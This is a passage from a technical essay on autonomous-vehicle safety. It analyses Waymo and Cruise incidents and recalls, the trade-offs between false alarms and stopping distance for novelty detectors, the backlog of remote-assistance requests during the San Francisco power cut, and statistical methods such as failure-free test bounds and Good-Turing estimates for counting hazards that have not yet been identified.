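Suppose engineers replay a recording of the same stopped bus with the software from before and after the August release. The older software waits, but the newer software may drive on. A separate detector that scores only the camera images gives the same result both times because the images are identical, so no threshold on that score can separate the safe case from the hazardous one.

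An input-novelty alarm would therefore probably not have helped. Counting perception errors might not have helped either, if the car recognised the bus correctly. A simple rule against moving while the stop arm is out seems more promising, if the car can reliably detect the arm. Developers could take that rule from traffic law without foreseeing the interaction that led the car to break it.

Of the three cases, this one fits Area 3 best because the developers apparently released the software without knowing about the behaviour. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company began installing a fix on 5 November. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the regulator opened its own investigation after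 a media report of one incident.

Later events weakened the case's apparent success as an example of discovery. The fleet had revealed an unknown hazard, and engineers had changed every car within about eight weeks. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is now examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after November 2025. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo told the press that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

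One incident after the fix had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The query suggests that the system was uncertain, so the failure was in the response to what was in effect an alarm.

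### How much the cases reveal about v

Two more Waymo recalls from 2026 also involve failures after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

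The last column of the table is inference in every row.

| Failure | What was unfamiliar | Where the failure arose | Could an input-novelty alarm have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | Probably a person pushing a bicycle, and a crossing the design did not allow for | Classification, prediction and braking logic | Yes, if it had triggered braking |
| Gates and chains | Perhaps the barriers or their position | Detection or response | Perhaps, in some of the collisions |
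| Stopped school buses | The interaction between a new prediction method and an existing rule | Prediction and planning | Probably not |
| Flooded lanes | Perhaps the water, but the system detected it | Response | Probably not, unless it forced a full stop |
| Construction zones | Perhaps the layout of some zones | Recognition, priorities or both | Perhaps, where the car failed to recognise the zone |

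These cases show that v is less than 100 per cent. Some hazards that developers did not foresee involve scenes that we would expect a detector to classify as ordinary.

Recall reports are not enough to estimate v, and there are reasons to think they make it look too low. A recall usually concerns a recurring defect, which is more likely to involve common objects such as gates and buses than a boat in the road. A strange object that causes one crash may never lead to a recall. If a vehicle already has a working novelty detector, the failures it prevents won't appear in recall reports, so the reports will mostly contain failures it could not catch.

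A developer could partly answer this question by replaying hazardous events found in other ways, such as collisions, citations and disagreements during silent testing, and counting how many the detector flags. For the gates and chains, that would mean running a detector on recordings of the 16 collisions that were not used to train it. The result would describe only hazards that somebody had already found, but it would measure how often the detector flags dangerous events, whether or not they look unusual.

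## Does an alarm bring the vehicle to safety in time?

A car can crash even when a detector flags a dangerous event, if the car responds too late or in the wrong way. In the residual-rate formula, r is the share of correct alarms followed by such a crash, and the earlier fleet calculations set it to zero.

### A time and distance budget

The car in the earlier example is approaching the overturned lorry at 110 km/h. After the first high novelty score, the system has to confirm the alarm, decide to act, brake or hand over to a driver, and bring the car to a stop.

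The table assumes a detector that scores ten frames a second and raises an alarm after five high scores in a row. It also assumes that the decision takes 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, and the vehicle then slows at 6 metres per second squared. The driver's reaction time is 2 to 3 seconds, the range for unexpected hazards at night in a crash analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator.

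| Stage | Automatic braking | Handover to a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the alarm | 0.4 s, 12 m | 0.4 s, 12 m |
| Deciding to act | 0.1 s, 3 m | 0.1 s, 3 m |
| Driver's reaction | None | 2–3 s, 61–92 m |
| Brake build-up | 0.2 s, 6 m | 0.2 s, 6 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5.1 s, 78 m | 5.1 s, 78 m |
| Total | 5.8 s, 99 m | 7.8–8.8 s, 160–191 m |

Exponent's figures are for people who are already driving. Someone who had been reading while the car drove itself would probably need longer.

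At these distances, the detector has to react to an obstacle that is still small in the image. In the earlier example with the 1,920-pixel camera, the lorry's roof is about 42 pixels high at 99 metres and 22 to 26 pixels high at the distances needed for a handover. A detector that works well on large, clear pictures of obstacles may not react to such a small patch.

A late alarm can still reduce the harm. If the first high score comes at 80 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 55 km/h instead of 110, with a quarter of the kinetic energy. This is still a failed response under the formula, although the passengers are much more likely to survive.

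### Thousands of false alarms for each correct one

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of hazardous novel scenes and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of all other scenes. If one scene in 100,000 is hazardous and novel, then 100,000 scenes produce on average

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms
- 99,999 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

That is about 5,300 false alarms for each correct one, so the chance that any given alarm is correct is about 0.02 per cent.

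If a scene lasts ten seconds, the car raises a false alarm every 200 seconds on average, or about every 6 km at 110 km/h. The assumed hazard rate is also high, at one hazardous novel scene every 31,000 km. If the rate were instead one unknown hazardous event per million kilometres, as in the earlier fleet example, the car would raise about 170,000 false alarms for each correct one.

Catching more hazards hardly changes the ratio of false alarms to correct ones. Even a detector that caught every hazardous scene would raise 5,000 false alarms for each correct one. To get one false alarm per correct one, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one scene in 20 to about one in 105,000.

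How much this matters depends on what the car does when the alarm sounds. Suppose it makes an emergency stop every time, and each correct alarm prevents one crash. The detector then prevents more crashes than it causes only if fewer than one in about 5,300 needless stops causes a crash. Needless braking is a recognised defect. The recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) covers up to 1,194 Cruise vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

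### What it costs to reduce false alarms

The five-frame rule in the time budget is one way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the rates of 95 and 5 per cent apply to single frames and errors in different frames are independent. The rule then gives a false alarm in about one in 3.2 million five-frame runs. But the detector also has to flag the lorry in all five frames, so the miss rate rises from 5 per cent for a single frame to 23 per cent for the run. Requiring high scores in at least four of the five frames is a better compromise, with a miss rate of 2 per cent and a false alarm in about one run in 33,000.

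Real frames are not independent, so the benefit is smaller. A bridge with an unusual mural looks unusual in every frame, so a five-frame rule will not prevent the false alarm. Waiting also uses 12 metres of the distance budget, and the rule can miss a hazard that appears only briefly before the collision.

Designers can also ignore novelty outside the car's planned path. If 90% of false alarms come from odd-looking buildings, verges and vehicles in other lanes, this cuts the ratio from about 5,300 to 530. But the detector then ignores hazards that have not yet entered the path. Uber's software in Tempe similarly ignored unclassified objects unless they were directly in the car's way.

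A graded response leaves the number of alarms unchanged but makes each false one less disruptive. At a moderately high score, the car might slow from 110 to 90 km/h, which shortens the total stopping distance from 99 to 70 metres. If this lasts 30 seconds, a false alarm delays the passengers by about five seconds. However, a real hazard with a moderate score also gets the mild response, so if the lorry's score never rises high enough to trigger full braking, the car hits it at 90 km/h.

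### Designing the detector and the brakes together

A novelty detector also takes computing time from the software it monitors. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) studies this problem in a simulated car with one camera. An object detector and a novelty detector took turns on the same small graphics processor, and either could trigger the emergency brake. If either detector missed its deadline, the system discarded its work without acting on it.

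The images came from 100 clips of city driving in the CARLA simulator. The researchers added ten levels of artificial rain, from none to 90 per cent, and counted anything above 10 per cent as novel, because the object detector's performance began to degrade there.

They defined risk as the probability of each type of failure multiplied by its severity, added together:

Risk = 3 × P(no braking for a hazard) + 1 × P(braking without a hazard)

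The weights reflect their assumption that failing to brake can cause a head-on collision and needless braking can cause a rear-end one. They then searched for the combination of image sizes, thresholds and novelty detector type that gave the lowest risk while using no more processor time on average than the original system.

| | Object detector alone, 4 frames/s | Both, 3 frames/s | Both, 4 frames/s | Both, 5 frames/s |
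|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.634 | 0.274 | 0.210 | No feasible design |
| Image size for object detector (pixels) | 192 × 192 | 384 × 384 | 160 × 160 | – |
| Image size for novelty detector (pixels) | – | 16 × 16 | 64 × 64 | – |
| Average processor use | 93% | 66% | 92% | – |

At four frames a second, adding the novelty detector cut the risk from 0.634 to 0.210, a reduction of 67 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 42.3 per cent, which matches the absolute difference between the two values. The best design gave the object detector smaller images to make room for the novelty detector. Detectors based on reconstruction error did worse in every experiment because they often missed their deadlines.

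The result is good evidence that developers should design the two components together, but weaker evidence that the resulting system would be usable. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which has a weight of one, so the system must have braked needlessly in more than a tenth of the test frames. Eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset counted as novel, so a normal drive would probably produce fewer false alarms, but it would also contain far fewer real hazards.

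A low frame rate is another limitation. At four frames a second, confirming an alarm over five frames takes one second, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 31 metres. That would raise the total distance in the time budget from 99 to about 118 metres.

Rain was also the only novelty in the test, and Yuhas and Easwaran tuned the better type of novelty detector to respond to it. They acknowledge that their risk values are valid only if the test data contain the same distribution of edge cases as real driving. The experiment therefore does not provide a value of r for unidentified hazards.

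### When stopping is dangerous

The calculations so far have treated a stopped car as safe. Suppose another car is following one second behind on the motorway, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. According to Exponent's analysis, most drivers can respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead within that time. Even if both cars brake equally hard, the following car hits the lead car about four seconds after the lead car begins to brake, with a speed difference of 32 km/h.

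*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier simulation of a similar situation, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows. Under the simulation's assumptions, this fallback was unsafe. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

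To pull over safely after a novelty alarm, the car has to find a gap in the traffic and a clear hard shoulder, but the alarm suggests that the car's perception may be unreliable. Brettin and colleagues address a related problem in remote driving, where a car may lose its connection in a place its automated system cannot handle. They propose a dedicated system for the minimal risk manoeuvre and would permit driving only where that system can carry it out. A developer could apply the same idea to novelty alarms by giving the fallback controller its own sensors, such as radar, but would have to show that the unfamiliar scene does not make those sensors unreliable too.

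The danger may also continue after the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available, which is not necessarily a safe one. Under European Union rules, a fully automated car may leave that condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. A novelty score does not identify a cause, so the operator would first have to work out what was unusual about the scene, perhaps while the car blocked a lane.

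### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Exponent's analysis, the Cruise car had detected and tracked her, but its planning software did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

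The car was travelling at 18.4 mph (about 30 km/h). To avoid her, it would have had to request braking almost exactly when she landed, which left no time to confirm an alarm over several frames. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either.

The car stopped after hitting her, but then moved forward again. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still according to the type of collision. It wrongly classified this one as a side collision and began to pull over, with the woman underneath. Exponent found that the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

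The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but a map error caused the software to reject that position. A different alarm ended the dragging. The system detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others and stopped the car immediately.

The collision alarm was therefore correct, but the response made the woman's situation worse. The alarm came from a collision detector, so the crash provides no evidence about how well novelty detectors recognise hazards. It shows that a response can be dangerous if it depends on correctly diagnosing an unusual event. Staying still would have been safer here, and Cruise's revised software would have done that. But Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many other types of collision, because a stationary car in traffic is also a hazard.

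### Many alarms at once

The formula also assumes that each car's response succeeds or fails independently of the others. That assumption can be wrong when one event triggers alarms in many cars that all need the same people to respond.

Suppose ten remote operators serve a fleet and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. If ten cars send requests at the same time, they all get an answer within 30 seconds, but with 400 cars the last one waits 20 minutes. Testing cars individually would not reveal this delay.

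On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

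Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on autonomously. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve it. The surge in requests began at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. A summary of a later city hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

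The delays affected other people's safety. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others obstructed fire crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its records were not designed to measure the effect of automated vehicles, and that the power cut itself caused some of the disruption.

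Robotaxis also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, operators may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently. In Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed.

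Novelty detectors could cause the same problem during wildfire smoke or a city's first snowfall in years, when every car's camera images become unfamiliar at once. A developer who estimates r from isolated alarms could then be far too optimistic. As a remedy, Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as having a power cut, so that its cars send fewer confirmation requests there. Fewer requests shorten the queues but give remote workers fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.

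### Driving on with restrictions

Supporters of runtime alarms reply that a car does not always have to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitoring the ODD so that a car restricts its driving before it reaches an unsafe condition. Brettin and colleagues use the term "fail-degraded" for a system that keeps working safely after a fault, but less well than normal. Kröger and Brettin discuss proposals in which a car continues within a restricted ODD, for example by driving more slowly in freezing conditions, or "limps" to a better place to stop.

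Cruise had five levels of response to faults. After a harmless fault, the car could finish its shift. After a more serious one, it might have to finish its current trip under stricter limits or pull over. If the main driving system failed completely, the car would stop quickly in its lane.

This approach suits faults whose effects engineers understand. If a car loses a side-facing camera, they can work out which manoeuvres remain safe. A high novelty score provides less information, because the car may be perceiving an unfamiliar scene well or missing the most important object in it. Some systems try to choose a response while the vehicle is running. Hodge and colleagues describe one called FORTRESS, which uses large pre-trained AI models to generate fallback plans for robots and accepts a plan if it is not close to a known failure state. That check provides little protection against failures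 nobody has identified.

Slowing down helps even if the cause of the alarm is unknown, because it gives the rest of the system more time to respond. Suppose the object detector first registers the lorry at 40 metres. With the 0.7-second delay from the time budget included, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time falls from the earlier figure of 79 km/h to about 65 km/h. An early novelty alarm that slowed the car to 65 km/h could prevent the crash without itself triggering an emergency stop. But if the object detector never registers the lorry and the novelty score never triggers full braking, the car hits it at 65 km/h. Driving that slowly on a motorway also creates a risk from faster traffic behind, so developers would still have to include the harm from false alarms in the total.

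## Can the remaining unknown hazards be counted?

The fleet calculations all depend on λ, the rate at which a car meets unidentified hazards, and they use an invented value for it. A developer who claims that Area 3 has shrunk needs a measured value. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total number of unknown hazards without listing them, either by counting failures over a long driving distance or by recording how often driving reveals something new.

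### Number, probability and risk

Suppose a car has N unknown hazardous scenarios. It meets scenario i at a rate of λ_i per million kilometres, and each encounter causes an average harm of h_i on some scale of injury. A statement about "the remaining unknowns" could then refer to any of these totals:

- the number of scenarios, N
- their total rate, λ = λ_1 + … + λ_N
- their risk, R = λ_1 h_1 + … + λ_N h_N

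Neither N nor λ accounts for severity. A car with 500 unknown ways of bumping a kerb at walking pace has a larger N than a car with one unknown way of hitting a lorry at 110 km/h, and may well have a higher λ, but it could still be safer.

The acceptance criterion in ISO 21448 concerns R. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and sets no limit on N. The standard's wording is inconsistent, though. Putze and colleagues found that it also applies "risk" and "acceptance criterion" to hazardous behaviour, hazards and hazardous events, without explaining what the terms mean there. Birkemeyer and colleagues quote a passage about the "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour", which concerns λ.

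Developers can use λ in place of R if they assume that every event causes harm. An annex to the standard does roughly this for automatic emergency braking, in an example that Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. The system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, although most needless braking would not end in a collision. Developers set this limit by dividing the distance driven in a country each year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 60,000 collisions, the limit is one event every 10 million kilometres, or 0.1 per million, the same as in the earlier fleet example. Under the annex, developers can also apply a safety factor to make the limit stricter.

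### What failure-free driving proves

If hazardous events happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−λd). After d kilometres without an event, a tester can reject every rate that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−λd) = 0.05 gives the largest rate that survives:

λ = ln(20) / d ≈ 3 / d

If each of n independent trials has failure probability q, the probability of no failures is (1 − q)^n. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives a q of about 3/n. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) start from this equation for nuclear protection systems.

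To show that hazardous events occur less than once every 10 million kilometres, a car has to drive 30 million kilometres without one. A hundred test cars each covering 600 kilometres a day would take 500 days.

An upper bound on the rate of all hazardous behaviour is the most direct evidence a developer can get about Area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios. The rate from unknown scenarios cannot exceed this bound, and the developer does not have to identify any of them to obtain it. However, the bound does not show how many unknown scenarios remain, since a rate of one event per 10 million kilometres could come from one scenario or from a million.

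According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the 95 per cent figure means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safe enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test.

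Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, use a prior that treats all event rates as equally plausible. After d kilometres without an event, the probability of driving another x kilometres without one is then d/(d + x). So a car that has driven 30 million kilometres without an event has only an even chance of driving another 30 million without one, and a fleet of such cars driving 100 million kilometres a year has a 23 per cent chance of an event-free first year.

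Rarer events need far more driving. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) takes one critical mishap per 100 million miles as the target and recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. The upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Betschinske and colleagues note that a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 ones. The annex's method would require an infeasible distance for Level 3, so the draft's figure must rest on some other argument.

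### What breaks the bound

Kilometres driven by one software version are direct evidence only about that version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that strong prior evidence of reliability could reduce the required distance to a feasible one. But it says data from earlier versions would probably be of little use for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain how the new model differs from the old one. Waymo's school-bus failure, for example, came from a software release in August 2025, so no amount of failure-free driving before then could have ruled it out.

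The bound may not hold if customers drive in different conditions from the tests. Suppose 2 per cent of the 30 million test kilometres, or 600,000, were on snow, but 20 per cent of customers' driving is. On snow alone, the test supports only a bound of 3/600,000, or 5 events per million kilometres. If all the events happen on snow, the customers' rate could be 20 per cent of 5, which is 1 per million and ten times the original bound. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a class of demand with 6 tests out of 3,000 rises from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent of use, and the bound becomes 40 times worse. With 300 more tests of that class, the bound only a little more than doubles, but testers can add such tests only for conditions they can name.

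**Dependent trials.** A car could also reach 30 million kilometres by driving the same 100-kilometre route 300,000 times. It would meet the same junctions and gates each time, so the later trips would provide very little evidence about other roads. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that some failures are neither random nor independent. They also describe the "pesticide paradox", in which debugging software until it passes a simulation removes only the bugs that the simulation can find.

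The bound also requires someone to notice every failure. That is fairly easy for a nuclear protection system, which either shuts the reactor down or does not, but harder for a car that passes a fallen tyre with 20 centimetres to spare. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) proposes treating unclear records cautiously. If two failures occurred and each could be of either of two kinds, the assessor calculates the confidence for every possible split (none and two, one and one, two and none) and uses the lowest.

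### Starting again after a failure

The ISO 21448 bibliography includes a paper by Littlewood and Wright on a problem that arose in testing a reactor protection system. The system had to handle about 4,600 simulated demands without failure to support a claim, at 99 per cent confidence, that it failed on fewer than one in a thousand demands. If it failed during the test, engineers would fix the fault, and Littlewood and Wright asked how long the next test should be.

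One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the original test, which ignores both its earlier success and its earlier failure. A car that averages one hazardous event per 10 million kilometres has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 30-million-kilometre test. Developers who kept restarting would pass after 20 attempts on average, even if their fixes did nothing.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all the driving and all the failures so far. One kind of rule they offer requires confidence that the rate is below a limit, and the other requires a high probability that the car will complete some future distance without an event. The table applies their formulas to the car, with the second rule set so that both rules require the same test distance if no events occur. This means requiring a 95 per cent chance of no event in the next 1.6 million kilometres.

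| Failures found and fixed | Total distance, limit on the rate | Total distance, prediction of future driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km | 30 million km |
| 1 | 47 million km | 61 million km |
| 2 | 63 million km | 92 million km |

If the car fails after 1 million kilometres, it needs 46 million more under the rate rule and 60 million more under the prediction rule. If it fails after 29 million, the rate rule requires only 18 million more, which is less than the original test. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for safety-critical systems because under it a failure always makes the next test longer.

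Neither rule counts any benefit from the repair, because nobody knows how much of the danger it removed. But both assume that the repair did not make things worse, which Littlewood and Wright admit is not conservative. For example, the change that made the radar react to stationary lorries might also have made the vehicle brake for bridges.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A failure-free test uses very little of the data the cars record. Most drives contain no hazardous event, but they do contain encounters, some common and some seen only once. The proportion seen only once gives information about what the cars have not met yet.

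I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Suppose engineers sort n independent encounters into types, and type i has probability p_i. The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that have not appeared. Type i stays unseen through n encounters with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum over all types of

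p_i (1 − p_i)^n

A type appears exactly once with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, or singletons. Dividing by n leaves the sum of

p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters. One encounter hardly matters when n is large, so the Good-Turing estimate is simply

missing mass ≈ singletons / n

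With 40 singletons in 10,000 encounters, the estimate is 0.4 per cent, so about one encounter in 250 should be of a type new to the cars.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show how accurate this estimate is. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error is about 0.8 percentage points in the worst case, twice the estimate. The error is usually much smaller. For example, if 10 types appeared exactly twice, their formula gives an error of about 0.08 points.

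*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) distinguishes the missing mass from the number of missing types. The Chao estimator addresses the number, using singletons and types seen twice. With 40 singletons and 10 types seen twice, its usual form gives a lower bound of 40² / (2 × 10) = 80 unseen types. The same missing mass of 0.4 per cent could equally be spread over 80 million types, and no sample of 10,000 encounters could distinguish the two cases.

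Most new types will be harmless. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a version that counts only "interesting" types, here the hazardous ones. Suppose the 10,000 encounters came from a million kilometres of driving and 3 of the 40 singletons made the car behave hazardously. The estimate of λ, the rate of new hazardous types, is then 3 per million kilometres. Engineers could also weight each singleton by its severity to estimate R. But an estimate of 0.1 per million kilometres for λ would require 10 million kilometres of driving for every hazardous singleton, so the developer would still have to drive a long distance.

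### The same data, sorted differently

Good-Turing estimates depend on what counts as a type. The next table sorts the same 10,000 encounters in three ways, with invented counts.

| How engineers define a type | Types seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Object, position, colour, weather and time of day | 3,000 | 30% |
| Object and position, such as "lorry on its side" | 40 | 0.4% |
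| Broad category, such as "large obstacle in the lane" | 2 | 0.02% |

The rows all describe the same events on the road. Coarser types leave fewer singletons, because a lorry on its side and a boat off its trailer become two examples of the same type. A developer who wanted a small number could get one by choosing broad types.

A sensible definition would put two encounters in the same type only if the car handles them in the same way. If the object detector recognises blue roofs but misses white ones, "lorry on its side" is too broad, and engineers who have seen the car brake for a blue lorry would wrongly consider the type covered. If the car brakes for anything large, "large obstacle in the lane" is specific enough and colour doesn't matter. But nobody knows which details matter for hazards that nobody has identified, so the estimate can only be as accurate as the engineers' guess about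 those details.

Engineers also need to count encounters rather than camera frames. If they count ten successive frames of one overturned lorry as ten observations, the lorry is no longer a singleton, and the estimate falls.

### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from types that have never appeared to types that have appeared too seldom. They define

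B_n(τ) = the total probability of all states seen fewer than τ times in n samples

With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. With τ = 5, it also includes states with one to four examples, on the view that a model needs several examples of a state before anyone can rely on the model there.

They tested the measure on wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on driving. In one set of sensor data, they first defined a state by activity alone, such as walking, and then added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The number of observed states rose from 14 to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass also rose. B_n(5) reached about 95 per cent with a still finer definition on a second set of sensor data, and was about the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

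Pal and colleagues take the agreement between such different fields as evidence that deployed machine learning systems generally have thin coverage, meaning that most of what they encounter is poorly represented in their data. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because both depend on how finely the researchers divided the states, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes will leave most codes with fewer than five patients.

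The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing method, but it computes the results by taking each state's share of the sample as its probability. A state that never appeared then has probability zero, so B_n(1) is always zero. The 95 per cent therefore describes only rare states that the researchers had seen.

A model can perform well even on states with thin coverage. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into accuracy on well-supported states and accuracy on the rest, weighted by the blind-spot mass B_n(τ). If a model is 99 per cent accurate on well-supported states and 90 per cent accurate on the rest, a blind-spot mass of 95 per cent gives an overall accuracy of 90.5 per cent. A separate test is needed to measure how well the model generalises to rare states.

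### The heavy-tail argument

The number of hazards that developers have fixed can be a misleading measure of progress, as a simple calculation in Koopman's 2018 slides shows. Two cars each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and each drives a billion test miles. The table also gives the number of surprise types discovered, and assumes that the developers fix all of them perfectly at the end.

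| | Few common types | Very many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each type occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types discovered and fixed | 100 | About 995 |
| Distance between surprises afterwards | Almost certainly none left | 1.01 million miles |

The developers of the second car fix ten times as many hazards but improve its safety by only 1 per cent. Its hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that each rare type adds negligible risk, but there are so many rare types that together they make up most of the risk.

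In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Michael Wagner apply this to ISO 21448 and warn, on that basis, that finding enough hazards may be unaffordable. They imagine a campaign with 10 million miles of road tests and 100 million miles of recorded driving, which is used for 10 billion miles of simulation. A hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the road tests. If it is absent from the recordings, the simulation may never include it, however long it runs.

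Good-Turing estimation can distinguish Koopman's two cars. Almost none of the first car's thousand surprises belong to a type seen only once, but about 990 of the second car's do, so the estimate is that 99 per cent of the second car's future surprises will be of new types. If a developer reports how many types have been seen only once, along with fixes, an assessor can check for a heavy tail, provided that they agree on what counts as a type.

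### Is the tail that heavy?

The main reply is again that one broad fix can cover many rare types. Koopman himself accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations will help. Whether it helps enough depends on whether the fixes generalise, which developers can test by holding back some members of a class and trying the fix on them.

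Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi incidents involve fairly common situations, such as school buses. If a few common hazards cause most of the harm, fixing them would reduce it a lot. But common hazards also attract more reporting because they cause repeated incidents, and rare hazards would remain after developers had fixed the common ones.

Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a system on a known problem does not always fix it, and cites the school buses as an example. In his 2018 arithmetic he assumed that every fix would work, so if anything he underestimated the developers' task.

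Simulation can make the search faster. O'Kelly (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, concentrates trials on dangerous combinations, then corrects for this to estimate the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic. On a motorway scenario, this was 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the same aim, using the example of a car following too closely when the car ahead brakes. Both approaches need a model of ordinary traffic, so, like other scenario searches, they miss anything the model leaves out. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of shortening road tests and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

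Koopman and Wagner would release a car once practicable testing and sound engineering give reason to expect acceptable safety, and then use field data to narrow the uncertainty. Near misses are particularly useful because they are much more common than crashes. Because this approach measures safety partly on the first customers, it requires developers to respond to every incident without waiting for a pattern of crashes.

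The heavy-tail argument also supports the use of runtime alarms, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that cars will need a way to detect surprises. Koopman's later article suggests that remote assistants could help in such cases, but warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in them, so the car may not ask for help.

### Can alarms do the counting?

A fleet with novelty detectors produces a continuous count of unfamiliar scenes, and it is tempting to read a falling alarm rate as a shrinking Area 3. If a share ν of scenes is novel, the detector catches a share D of those, and it raises false alarms on a share F of the others, the alarm rate is

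A = νD + (1 − ν)F

and therefore

ν = (A − F) / (D − F)

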